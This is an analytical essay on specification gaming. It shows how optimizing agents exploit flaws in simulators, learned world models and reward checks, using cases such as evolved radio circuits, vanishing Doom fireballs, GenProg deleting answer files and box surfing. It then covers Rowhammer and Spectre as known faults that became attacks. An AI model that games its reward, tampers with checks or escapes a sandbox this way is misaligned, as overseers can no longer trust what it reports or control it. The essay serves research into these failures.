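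Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. The circuits scored well because the readings covered only 2 ms, and the signals were steady enough for that long. A 25 kHz oscillator completes 50 cycles in 2 ms, but a signal whose frequency drifted over a tenth of a second could still pass.

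The copper tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very weak signal could produce a measurable voltage. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone held a hand nearby and fell if that person was earthed. This supports the explanation, although Bird and Layzell don't report switching off the computers, which would have tested it directly.

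The real oscillators are harder to explain than the radio. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 percent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance Layzell expected in the circuit failed to oscillate. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Nothing suggests that they used unknown physics, but nobody has diagnosed them, so, like the HalfCheetah's gait, they can't be classified.

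### Thompson's circuit

Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a chip whose cells a computer can rewire by loading new settings. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It could use 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells but had no clock and no external parts for measuring time. Signals cross a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, and many people thought the task impossible. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it without visible errors.

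Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. He fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and undid the change if performance suffered. This left 32 cells. A few of them had no connected path through which their outputs could affect the result, yet fixing them still made the circuit worse. The damage was slight for some, such as a stray pulse or a short delay, but severe for one, which also had two active connections routed through it. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

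Thompson's measurements show that the circuit was less delicate than Lehman and colleagues' later summary suggests. They write that it worked only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions and exploited peculiarities of the particular chip. Thompson found that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, and made occasional errors when he warmed it with a light bulb or opened the windows on a cool evening. Moving it to another part of the same chip reduced its score by about 7 percent. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

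Unlike the radio, Thompson's circuit did what he wanted, so it wasn't a case of cheating. It is relevant here because it used a channel that wasn't in the circuit diagram.

### What makes a channel new?

The radio meets the prior-description test because engineers had dealt with radio interference for most of the twentieth century. In 1979 the US Federal Communications Commission limited emissions from computers because they disrupted radio and television reception. The radio also meets the standard-defence test, because an earthed metal box would have kept out most of the signal and engineers routinely avoid leaving sensitive inputs unconnected. In a later article, Bird and colleagues explain that the result was possible only because they had relaxed many conventional engineering constraints.

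The same goes for Thompson's circuit. Chip designers call unwanted coupling between neighbouring wires crosstalk. They normally use a clock so that each part of a chip reads a signal only after it has settled, but Thompson deliberately left out the clock to see what evolution would do without it.

Bird and Layzell anticipated one source of interference but missed another. British mains electricity alternates at 50 Hz and leaks into sensitive circuits as a hum, so they chose the 60 Hz threshold to keep the hum from counting as oscillation.

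Radio was therefore a new channel only in that the designers' model of the task omitted it. An interference engineer who saw a sensitive, unshielded input in a room full of computers would have listed radio signals as a possible source of interference, though perhaps without predicting that a circuit picking them up would score highly as an oscillator. The radio is good evidence that a search can find effects its designers left out, but not that it can discover previously unknown ones.

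There was also a precedent for a device that developed its own sensor. In 1958, the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated a dish of iron salt solution in which metal threads grew between electrodes. Pask rewarded useful behaviour with more current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day, he trained one such device to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, although he had given it no microphone. Bird and Layzell describe their radio as the second device to construct a sensor in this way.

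### Closed programs and open hardware

Evolution couldn't have found the radio in an ordinary circuit simulator, because the simulator would have had no radio waves in it. Taylor (2003) makes the general point in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems* that simulated organisms can evolve only the ways of interacting with their environment that the designer provides. A simulator exploit can use only what the code computes, including what it computes wrongly, whereas hardware exposes the agent to physical effects that nobody programmed.

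An earlier experiment by Layzell shows the difference. Some of his evolved circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to earth. When the researchers added a resistor to a simulation to represent the oscilloscope, the simulated circuit worked too, but they could add it only after noticing that path.

A program is closed only if something enforces its boundaries. GenProg's candidate repairs could delete the files containing the correct answers because they ran as ordinary programs with access to the disk. Rowhammer gets past correct code by physically disturbing the memory chip. The agents in hide-and-seek could only choose movements and actions from a fixed list. Giving an agent more access to the computer makes it more like Layzell's circuits.

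Even a completely closed program can surprise the people who wrote it. Lehman and colleagues point out that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The mathematical result they cite concerns programs in general, whereas a simulator with fixed memory has a finite number of states that someone could check in principle. In practice there are too many to check, since just 100 double-precision numbers can take about $10^{1926}$ combinations of values. A designer can therefore know that an agent is limited to what the code computes and still not know which states will score well.

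This kind of unpredictability doesn't make a class of failure new. Nobody can list every throw that sends a simulated ball through a wall, but a formula gives the speed at which balls start to pass through.

### Fireballs that never formed

In a learned simulator, or world model, a neural network learns from recorded examples to predict what happens next. The simulator is a closed program, but nobody wrote its rules, so people can't find a missing rule by reading the code.

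Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent inside a learned copy of a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs at the agent, which scores a point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely on these predictions.

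In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. The real game keeps track of each fireball separately, so dodging can't erase one. In the learned version, a fireball existed only as part of the network's numbers, which the network recalculated at each step using the agent's latest action, so movement could affect fireballs in ways the real game doesn't allow. Such tricks were easier to find because the controller also received the predicting network's internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to seeing a game engine's memory.

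As a remedy, they made the simulator more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained agents at five temperatures and compared each agent's average score in the learned simulator with its average score in the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
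| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random scored 210 in the real game, so training at the two lowest temperatures didn't help. The lowest temperature isn't a good example of an exploit, though. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the monsters in that version never fired, whatever the agent did, so an agent could get a nearly perfect score without finding any trick. Making fireballs disappear, by contrast, depended on particular movements.

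### Why optimizers exploit approximate models

Researchers had long known that optimizers exploit errors in approximate models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the idea to work on robot simulation in 1995 and on control theory in 1996. Models written by hand have the same weakness. Lehman and colleagues recount that William Punch and some physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists had carefully checked their model of the forces, but the algorithm produced a solution with all the atoms at the same point. After they corrected the model, it produced a solution that broke another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

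Searching harder can make this worse, even when the search has no information about where the model's errors are, because picking the best-looking plan favors errors that make a plan look better than it is. Suppose that many plans are equally good, but the model's estimate of each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking of 100 plans will seem about $2.5\sigma$ better than it is, on average, and the best-looking of a million will seem about $4.9\sigma$ better.

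*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is better in reality. The paper proves that if an agent can vary its policy continuously, every imperfect model is exploitable, apart from trivial exceptions. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and it doesn't show that the mistake will be large or that an agent will find it.

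The same work proves a limit on how large the mistake can be. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, and $H$ the number of steps the agent effectively looks ahead. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the model can't rate policy A above policy B by more than about $\delta H^2$ when B is really better by more than about $\delta H^2$. With $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is about 0.1 points for an agent that looks 10 steps ahead and 10 points for one that looks 100.

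Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect of searching longer. One task was to navigate between two rooms through a door. The planner tried 300 action sequences in a learned simulator, kept the 30 that seemed best, generated similar ones, and repeated the process. After 11 rounds, its plan worked in 56 percent of problems. After 30 rounds, that fell to 39 percent, although the simulator predicted better and better results. The final plans failed in 64 of the 122 problems that an earlier plan had solved.

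The cause was partly an ordinary data error. The bad plans exploited position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images, and when the researchers retrained a model on corrected labels, it succeeded in 82 percent of problems. The effect also varied widely. In six of the 13 combinations of simulator, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, the final plan failed on at most 8 percent of the problems that earlier plans had solved.

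Gaps in the data can be as damaging as errors. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained simulators of a four-legged robot on recordings in which it never fell. Policies trained in some of these simulators fell in at most 0.2 percent of simulated episodes. When Singh ran the same policies in a conventional physics engine, they fell in all 80 episodes. The simulators had no examples from which to predict a fall.

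Learned simulators can also make errors like those of physics engines. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, mentions objects that pass through each other, teleport or disappear. A learned simulator has no collision code to repair, so its developers have to change the training. Simulators built from language models can get the rules wrong too. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), an agent tried to dance in a simulated text adventure. The simulator responded that dancing was impossible there but awarded ten points, so the agent then tried singing.

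All of these cases meet the prior-description test, but the results of the standard-defence test are less clear. Randomness helped Ha and Schmidhuber's agent. Restricting plans to actions within the range of the training data helped Tian and colleagues on the two-room task, but the final plans still failed on 37 percent of the problems that earlier plans had solved. Another remedy, dating from around 1990, is to retrain the simulator on what the agent does.

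Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, used this remedy for a game between two teams of five heroes. Before the repairs, the agents repeatedly learned to avoid fighting, and their results in the real game collapsed. None of the measurements Kieto made inside the learned simulator showed these collapses. Retraining the simulator on the agents' own games, and keeping their policy close to the best one so far, raised their win rate from 34 to 70 percent when they played the side that could win. Kieto had to run about 46,000 matches in the real game to choose that best policy and collect the new data.

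## How the recorded cases sort

Agents searching for reward exposed most of the failures described so far. If ordinary testing finds the same failures, these agents had no special access to hidden flaws and were unusual in how they used common ones.

### Testing without a reward

Fuzzing (testing with random input) works on physics engines too. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) fuzzed four of them in *PhyFu*: Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp, Taichi, and Stanford's Nimble. Each engine simulated balls bouncing between walls and one other scene, such as a robot arm or a jumping elastic object. These engines also calculate gradients, which speed up training by showing how a small change in the starting state would alter the result.

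An engine that calculates motion wrongly seldom crashes, so Xiao and colleagues needed another sign of error. They relied on the fact that, in a system that has no friction and isn't chaotic, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state under the same forces. Their tool runs a scene, shifts the starting positions and speeds slightly, and runs it again. It then uses the engine's gradients to adjust the shift, step by step, to make the two final states match. In a correct engine, they match only once the shift has shrunk to almost nothing. If they match while the starting states still differ, the engine has calculated some motion wrongly. If they never match, the gradients are wrong.

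Xiao and colleagues ran 10,000 tests in each of the eight combinations of engine and scene, and 5,932 of the 80,000 tests (about 7 percent) revealed errors. Another 23 inputs crashed Taichi. The number of separate bugs is far smaller, because many inputs can trigger the same one. By publication, the team had traced seven bugs with the developers' help, and the developers had fixed two. The team treats 341 of the errors as possible false alarms. Most of the others were errors in gradients, which can mislead training but don't let an agent gain energy from nothing or pass through a wall. At most 38 percent of the errors involved the simulated motion itself.

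Two of the traced bugs closely resemble exploits. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each time step, which is how balls tunnel through walls and how the soft robots sank into the floor. A user had independently reported this fault after getting poor training results, and the developers called it "definitely one of the big problems plaguing most simulators". Nimble applied each push twice when several objects collided at once. In such a collision, two equal balls that met head-on and should have rebounded at their original speed would have left at three times that speed, with nine times the energy. A creature that triggered this by knocking its own limbs together might jump much as Sims's creatures did.

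The fuzzer also used its results to guide its search, giving priority to starting states unlike those that had already passed. This raised the number of errors it found by 13 to 195 percent, with the largest gains for bugs that needed an unusual coincidence, such as several simultaneous collisions. An agent's search is guided by its score, so it tends to find only errors that raise that score, while the fuzzer also finds errors that don't. But the fuzzer's method excludes friction, so it couldn't have tested how a walking creature grips the ground.

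### Sorting by appearance

Video game players also run into physics failures and often post videos of them. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 500 such clips, mostly from YouTube, and sorted them into 17 categories by the physical law each appeared to break.

| What the clip shows | Share of clips |
|---|---|
| Objects hovering or drifting in mid-air | 22.0% |
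| Objects accelerating upwards | 16.0% |
| Impossible postures, movements or anatomy | 13.8% |
| Objects passing through or into each other | 13.2% |
| Acceleration that doesn't match the force | 11.0% |
| Sudden rapid spinning | 5.0% |
| Objects appearing or vanishing | 4.8% |
| Motion that starts without a cause | 4.8% |
| Gravity acting late | 2.0% |
| Eight rarer categories, including faults in water, heat and light | 7.4% |

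Some of these clips closely resemble agents' exploits. In one, a person runs on the spot inside a stationary kayak and the kayak moves forward. The game seems to lack the same rule as the hide-and-seek simulator in which agents surfed on boxes.

The shares don't show how common each failure class is, because Li and colleagues had no access to the engines and classified only what they could see. When an engine pushes overlapping bodies apart, they may shoot upwards, spin or start moving for no visible reason, depending on the direction of the push. The table puts these three effects in separate rows, although they have the same cause. Failures with different causes can also look alike. In a clip of a police car hovering above a street, the programmer might have switched off gravity for the car, the car might be resting on an invisible collision shape, or the game might have stopped updating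 it to save computation. These faults need different repairs, so they belong to different failure classes.

The same problem affects reports of flying robots. tingxfan, in *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, described a simulated humanoid that learned to fly in PyBullet, the Python version of the Bullet engine. Its training was curiosity-driven, which usually means rewarding the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Another user replied that a four-legged robot had learned to fly while being trained to jump. A third had a robot that shot into the air whenever it began to fall over, and wanted a fix so they could program it properly. That user didn't mention any training, so the failure may have occurred without an agent searching for it.

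Erwin Coumans, Bullet's creator, answered that the cause could be joints hitting their limits, excessive forces, too long a time step, or something else. He suggested weaker motors and a shorter time step, but nobody reported back, so the flying robots remain undiagnosed until somebody tests them. Engine developers already know the first three causes, and the three robots may have flown for different reasons.

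### A can thrown out of a basket

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, an audit from October 2026, shows how much more work a full diagnosis takes. Researchers compare robot policies by how often they succeed at simulated tasks, and they usually count every failure against the policy. In one attempt at a task in the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, a policy called LingBot-VA correctly placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond time step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can weighed 10 grams, so it gained 2.4 joules, enough to send it about 25 metres straight up without air resistance. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

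The auditors wrote a program that records every time step and flags what they call contact artifacts, events in which an object moves faster, just after a contact, than gravity or the robot could have made it move. The program can also replay an attempt exactly, except for one setting changed partway through. Robotics engineers watched 40 of the flagged events from the can task and judged 37 physically implausible.

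The artifacts were concentrated in five tasks, all of which involved putting objects into thin-walled containers. LingBot-VA failed 44 times on these tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an artifact. On the benchmark's other 45 tasks, only 12 of its 146 failures contained one.

An artifact may occur during a failed attempt without causing the failure. When the auditors replayed the 40 failures with a temporary cap on how fast the engine could push bodies apart, 21 succeeded. Some artifacts may have helped, since a can that is ejected sometimes lands back in the basket. Of 19 successful attempts that contained an artifact, 10 failed when replayed with the cap.

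The failure also occurred without a learning agent, in RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which are given the exact position of every object. On the can task, 22 of these demonstrations failed. Sixteen of the failures contained an ejection, and 13 became successes with the cap.

#### Tracing the false contact

When an ejection began, the engine, PhysX 5.3.1, typically reported that the can was 21.5 mm deep in the basket wall, and it was correcting that overlap. In the attempts that the auditors traced, the overlap didn't exist. The two pieces reported as overlapping were typically 15 mm apart at the start of the step, and the can moved less than 1 mm during it.

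To find the distance between two convex pieces, PhysX uses a method from 1988 that builds triangles from the differences between their corner points. A triangle whose corners lie almost in a line makes the calculation unreliable, so the program discards it. PhysX 5.3.1 discarded any triangle $abc$ for which

$$|ab \times ac|^2 \le 2^{-23}$$

with lengths in metres. The left side is the square of twice the triangle's area, so it depends on the triangle's size as well as its shape. A right-angled triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm is perfectly well shaped, but this rule discards it.

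Small pieces of a thin wall can produce triangles like this. When PhysX discarded one, it could stop early with two points that weren't the closest, then choose a face of the wall that pointed the wrong way. It would report the gap between the objects, plus the thickness of the piece, as an overlap. The contact solver removed all of this false overlap in one step. Moving 21.5 mm in 4 milliseconds takes a speed of 5.4 metres per second, fairly close to the typical change of 4.4 that the auditors measured.

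PhysX 5.4.0 has a threshold of $2^{-46}$, which discards an isosceles right triangle only if its equal sides are shorter than about 0.35 mm. The auditors recalculated 20 false contacts outside the simulator. All 20 appeared with the old threshold and none with the new one, while four genuine overlaps were unchanged. They then changed only this threshold in RoboTwin's engine and ran the policies again. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new attempts, up from 89, and attempts with an artifact fell from 12 to none. A second policy went from 269 successes in 300 attempts to 290. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA's results hardly changed.

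#### How new was it?

The symptom was familiar to developers, who often call such ejections "physics explosions". The mechanism was known too. A section of NVIDIA's guide to PhysX headed "Overlapping objects explode" warns that bodies created in overlap may separate violently, and recommends capping the speed of separation. But the guide doesn't warn that the engine can report an overlap where there is none. The ejected cans were traced to that cause only through the audit.

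Even the newly diagnosed cause is an old kind of mistake. Numerical programmers have long known that a fixed tolerance can work for objects of one size and fail for others. PhysX's developers had already replaced the threshold by 2024, possibly without knowing about the ejected cans. The simulation software that RoboTwin runs on still included the older version, so a benchmark's users can encounter a fault that the engine's developers have already fixed.

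The recommended cap is also a worse defence than the new threshold. The auditors placed the can in the basket in 300 positions, nearly all overlapping it, and PhysX threw the can out in 91 percent of them, typically 1.55 m away. A cap of 1 metre per second reduced the typical distance to 10 cm, and a cap of 0.1 metres per second stopped the throws. But with the 1 metre per second cap on throughout, LingBot-VA's success rate at putting another object in a basket fell from 90 to 50 percent.

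Here the fault mostly hurt the robot. If the task had been to throw the can as far as possible, an agent could have learned to trigger the same fault, and the result would have looked like a clever exploit.

The auditors didn't explain everything they found. In another benchmark, RoboLab, some objects stuck to a gripper after it opened, and the auditors haven't repaired this. They also haven't traced the false contacts that PhysX reports in a third benchmark, RoboDojo.

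### The cases side by side

The table below applies the two tests to the exploits described so far and to Thompson's circuit and Layzell's working oscillators, which did their tasks in unexpected ways. It leaves out the ejected cans because no agent exploited them. "Loosely" means that older advice covered the flaw only in general terms, and "undiagnosed" means that nobody has confirmed a cause.

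| Case | What happened | Failure class | Who already knew | Described before? | Standard defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's jumpers | Hitting their own limbs launched them | Collision that adds energy or momentum | Computer animators | Yes | Unclear |
| Soft robots | Long time steps let them sink into the floor | Overlap | Animators, the simulator's makers | Yes | Yes |
| Hide-and-seek ramps | Hiders pushed ramps through walls | Overlap or tunnelling | Engine developers | Yes | Probably |
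| NERO robots | Wiggling carried them up walls | Undiagnosed | Someone familiar with the Torque engine | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| PyBullet humanoid | It learned to fly | Undiagnosed | The developer knew several possible causes | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Sims's swimmers | Twitching gained energy from the Euler method | Integration error | Numerical analysts | Yes | Yes |
| HalfCheetah | It ran with a very strange gait | Undiagnosed | Unknown | Undetermined | Undetermined |
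| Aircraft brakes | Enormous forces came out as zero | Overflow | Programmers | Yes | Yes |
| Tic-tac-toe | Distant moves used up opponents' memory | Unlimited use of memory | Security specialists | Yes | Yes |
| GenProg | A program deleted the correct answers | Unsafe default, excess permissions | Security specialists | Yes | Yes |
| Running away | The playground had no edge | Missing limit | Programmers, in general terms | Loosely | Unclear |
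| Box surfing | Agents could push without a foothold | Missing precondition | Some game developers | Loosely | No |
| StarCraft II | Units that left the area got expert help | Unsafe default | Security specialists | Loosely | Probably |
| NetHack | A hallucinated monster passed for the Oracle | Trust in information the agent can change | Security specialists | Yes | Yes |
| Minecraft | Items counted without being crafted | Trust in information the agent can change | Security specialists | Loosely | Probably |
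| Q\*bert, jumping off | The game didn't count a lost life | Undiagnosed | Players | Partly | Undetermined |
| Q\*bert, endless level | The level never ended | Undiagnosed, possibly an out-of-bounds write | Possibly some players | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Evolved radio | A circuit amplified nearby signals | Radio interference | Radio engineers | Yes | Yes |
| Layzell's oscillators | They worked without capacitors | Undiagnosed | Unknown | Undetermined | Undetermined |
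| Thompson's circuit | Unconnected cells affected the output | Probably crosstalk | Chip designers | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon atoms | All the atoms sat at one point | Optimizing against an approximate model | Control and robotics researchers | Yes | Unclear |
| Learned Doom | Movement made fireballs vanish | Optimizing against an approximate model | Control and robotics researchers | Yes | Unclear |

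Sixteen of the 22 cases are understood well enough to classify. Specialists had described the class of failure clearly for 12 of them and loosely for the other four. A standard defence would have worked in eight and probably in three more.

Box surfing is the only case that clearly fails the standard-defence test, and it comes closest to supporting the unknown-unknowns argument. But the developers of *Half-Life 2* had already blocked something very similar, so it is weak evidence for attacks that nobody could have listed in advance.

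Depending on the causes of the six undiagnosed cases, the share of new kinds of failure could be anywhere from zero to 27 percent. Exploits that fit a known class are easier to diagnose because specialists know what to look for, so the undiagnosed cases are somewhat more likely to include something new. However, the proposed explanation for Q\*bert's endless level is an ordinary programming error, and most of the causes that Coumans suggested for the flying humanoid are also familiar. The most likely reason that several of these cases remain undiagnosed is that nobody has spent the time to diagnose them.

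### What the sample leaves out

The 16 cases are a small sample, and they weren't drawn at random. Even if 17 percent of all exploits were new kinds of failure, a random sample of 16 would contain none about one time in 20. The cases also aren't fully independent, because three come from the same hide-and-seek experiment and Sims, Layzell and Q\*bert each account for two.

The sample is also far from random. Lehman and colleagues asked digital evolution researchers for stories through mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts from researchers and the rest from public sources. The two collections share some organisers. Both teams chose stories that were surprising, so the collections can't be used to estimate how often agents exploit simulators.

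The recorded cases were selected for surprise, so failures that baffled every specialist should be over-represented among them. Their absence from the diagnosed cases is therefore stronger evidence against new kinds of flaw than it would be in a neutral sample. But the selection depended on what surprised the researcher who ran the experiment, and a funny video is easier to appreciate than an obscure fault in arithmetic. A new kind of numerical error that improved a robot's gait by 3 percent would probably have looked like a slightly better gait, and nobody would have submitted it.

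Other exploits disappear because researchers fix them without finding out how they work. Lehman and colleagues describe the usual outcome as "Bugs are fixed, experiments are refocused". A researcher can often stop an exploit by capping a speed, thickening a wall or raising a minimum size, and then has little reason to look for the underlying error. Automatic safeguards can erase the evidence even sooner. When Taylor and Massey's program stopped a suspicious trial, it discarded the creature along with any unfamiliar failure the creature had found.

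The fuzzing study avoids some of these biases because Xiao and colleagues tested engines systematically and counted dull errors along with striking ones. They describe one bug from each engine in detail: the end-of-step contact check in Brax, the doubled pushes in Nimble, a compiler error that mistranslated code in Taichi, and a fault in how Warp reused stored GPU programs. All four are familiar kinds of mistake. But the team had traced only seven bugs behind thousands of errors, so this record is mostly undiagnosed too.

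Better records would make it possible to diagnose exploits later. The RoboTwin audit recommends saving the state at every time step so that anyone can replay an attempt and check it. The auditors could trace what ejected the cans because they had the starting conditions and every command sent to the robot's motors. A video of the flying humanoid or the HalfCheetah shows the strange movement but doesn't include the starting conditions or motor commands.

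## Known faults that became new attacks

Specialists had already described the class of failure behind most of the diagnosed simulator exploits, but an attacker who relies on known faults can still surprise people. The Rowhammer attack, for example, changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading other data stored nearby. Memory makers had known about the underlying fault for more than forty years before anyone published a working attack.

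### How reading memory can change it

A computer's main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks, so the computer refreshes every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds. The cells sit in rows, and to read a row, the memory must first open it by raising the voltage on a wire that runs along it. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that repeatedly opening and closing one row makes some cells in nearby rows leak faster. If such a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips.

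In the most sensitive chips, opening a row 139,000 times was enough to flip a bit. Each opening takes about 50 nanoseconds, so a program could do this in about 7 milliseconds, roughly a ninth of the time between refreshes. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the bit flips with a short program that needed no special privileges and wrote nothing to memory. It flipped thousands of bits on each of three Intel processors and dozens on an AMD one. A control program that read from a single address flipped none, because the row stayed open.

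Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and found the fault in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. Each generation of chips had become easier to disturb because its cells were smaller, held less charge and sat closer together.

### From a reliability problem to an attack

According to Kim and colleagues, manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip, the Intel 1103 of 1970, that cells disturb each other. They responded by insulating cells better and testing finished chips for errors. By 2012, Intel was filing patent applications that used the name "row hammer" for one form of this fault.

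In 2003, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel showed that a program could use random memory errors to escape from a Java virtual machine, which is supposed to confine the programs it runs. They caused the errors by heating the memory with a lamp, so someone had to be near the computer. With Rowhammer, a program could cause the errors itself, so nobody had to be nearby.

Kim and colleagues warned that somebody could probably develop their program into an attack that took control of a computer, but they left that work to others. Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published two such attacks within a year on the blog of Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws. They saw flipped bits on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested. One attack escaped from a sandbox, a program that confines untrusted code. The other flipped a bit in the tables that record which parts of memory a program may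 use, which gave an ordinary program access to all of the computer's memory.

Seaborn and Dullien had seen only one public source on Rowhammer that discussed security, the article by Kim and colleagues. They suggest that manufacturers may have considered Rowhammer only a reliability problem. A manufacturer could reasonably tolerate an error that appears once in a trillion ordinary operations, but an attacker can repeat the operation that causes it.

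Disturbance between cells was already a well-documented failure of memory chips in 2010, so Rowhammer meets the prior-description test. It fails the standard-defence test because the safeguards in general use did not reliably block it. Manufacturers were already insulating cells, testing chips and refreshing memory every 64 milliseconds, but most of the modules that Kim and colleagues tested still failed. Some expensive computers had partial protection from error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that it can repair small errors. This may be why Seaborn and Dullien saw no flipped bits on the desktops they tested, but none of the laptops they tested had such memory.

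The two tests give different results here, which matters to defenders. Sims could replace his simulator's integrator once he knew what was wrong, but the owner of a vulnerable laptop couldn't change how its memory physically behaves. *RowHammer* (2019), a retrospective on the memory problem, calls it perhaps the first circuit-level failure to cause a practical and widespread security vulnerability.

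### Defences that didn't last

The quickest repair was to refresh memory more often. Each opening takes 50 nanoseconds, so preventing 139,000 openings between refreshes would require refreshing about nine times as often, which would slow the computer and use more energy. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, recalls that almost all system vendors still raised the refresh rate, because it was the only practical change they could make to computers already in use. They didn't raise it enough to stop every attack. After a firmware update on one laptop, Seaborn and Dullien needed almost 40 minutes to flip a bit, which had taken them less than five minutes before.

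Kim and colleagues proposed a cheaper defence based on chance. Whenever a row opens, the computer refreshes its neighbours with a small probability $p$. The chance that the neighbours go through $N$ openings without one of these extra refreshes is

$$(1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $N = 139{,}000$, this is about one in $10^{60}$. But Mutlu reports that some newer chips can fail after about 10,000 openings, which raises the chance to about one in 22,000. Since 10,000 openings take half a millisecond, an attacker who kept trying would succeed within seconds. Raising $p$ to 0.005 would reduce the chance to less than one in $10^{21}$. The method still works, but only if designers raise $p$ as chips become more sensitive.

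Manufacturers mostly chose a different approach for DDR4, the next generation of memory. Their chips were designed to detect rows that a program was opening unusually often and refresh the rows next to them. Manufacturers advertised these chips as free of Rowhammer. In 2020, Mutlu and colleagues showed that an attacker could get past the defence by hammering more rows at once than the chip could track.

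The defences in DDR5, the next generation, failed too. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes Phoenix, a 2025 attack that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed. It was the first to take control of a standard desktop computer with DDR5 memory. Google concludes that current defences are insufficient, and supports a new standard that requires memory to count every opening of every row. The defence then depends much less on guessing which rows to watch, but existing DDR5 computers don't support the standard.

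The same thing happened with graphics processors. When researchers at the University of Toronto attacked the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card in 2025, NVIDIA recommended turning on error correction. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that the same team defeated that defence a year later. This type of error correction repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but three flipped bits can look like one, causing it to "repair" the wrong bit. With error correction off, the new attack flipped up to 377,552 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in the earlier attack, so blocks with several errors became much more likely.

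All of these attacks belong to the class that Kim and colleagues described in 2014. Each used a different method to get past a particular defence. An attacker can therefore keep defeating widely used safeguards for more than a decade without discovering a new class of failure.

Cataloguing a flaw doesn't always help defenders. Phoenix is an attack in which one row of memory disturbs another, but INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6202* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's record of it, assigns it to MITRE's class for programs that fail to release resources properly. Releasing resources properly wouldn't prevent the attack.

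### Spectre

Spectre, an attack on processors that became public in January 2018, is a stronger candidate for a new class. Since the 1990s, fast processors have guessed which instructions a program will need next and started on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. But data it fetched along the way can remain in its cache, a small, fast memory, which makes a later request for the same data faster.

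Security researchers had understood timing leaks for years before the Spectre attack. The cryptographer Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a computation takes can reveal a secret key, and by 2005 researchers were recovering keys from differences in cache timing. Spectre makes the processor mispredict which instructions to run next, so that it runs instructions that access secret data. The attack then uses cache timing to work out what the data was.

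The standard defence against timing leaks was to write sensitive programs so that neither their timing nor their memory use depended on a secret. This didn't reliably stop Spectre, because the processor could start executing instructions that a correct run of the program would never reach. Spectre needed a different defence, so it falls outside the older class of timing leaks, although both of its ingredients were in textbooks. Rowhammer stays within its older class because better insulation or frequent enough refreshing would prevent it.

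Spectre shows that a combination of known parts can require a new defence. Kocher's group and Jann Horn of Google found the combination independently, so finding it was within human ability. Processor makers are still repairing the defences they added. AMD (2026) lists a flaw that can let an attacker bypass barriers meant to stop a processor from running instructions before it knows whether they are needed.

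### Does the target have to cooperate?

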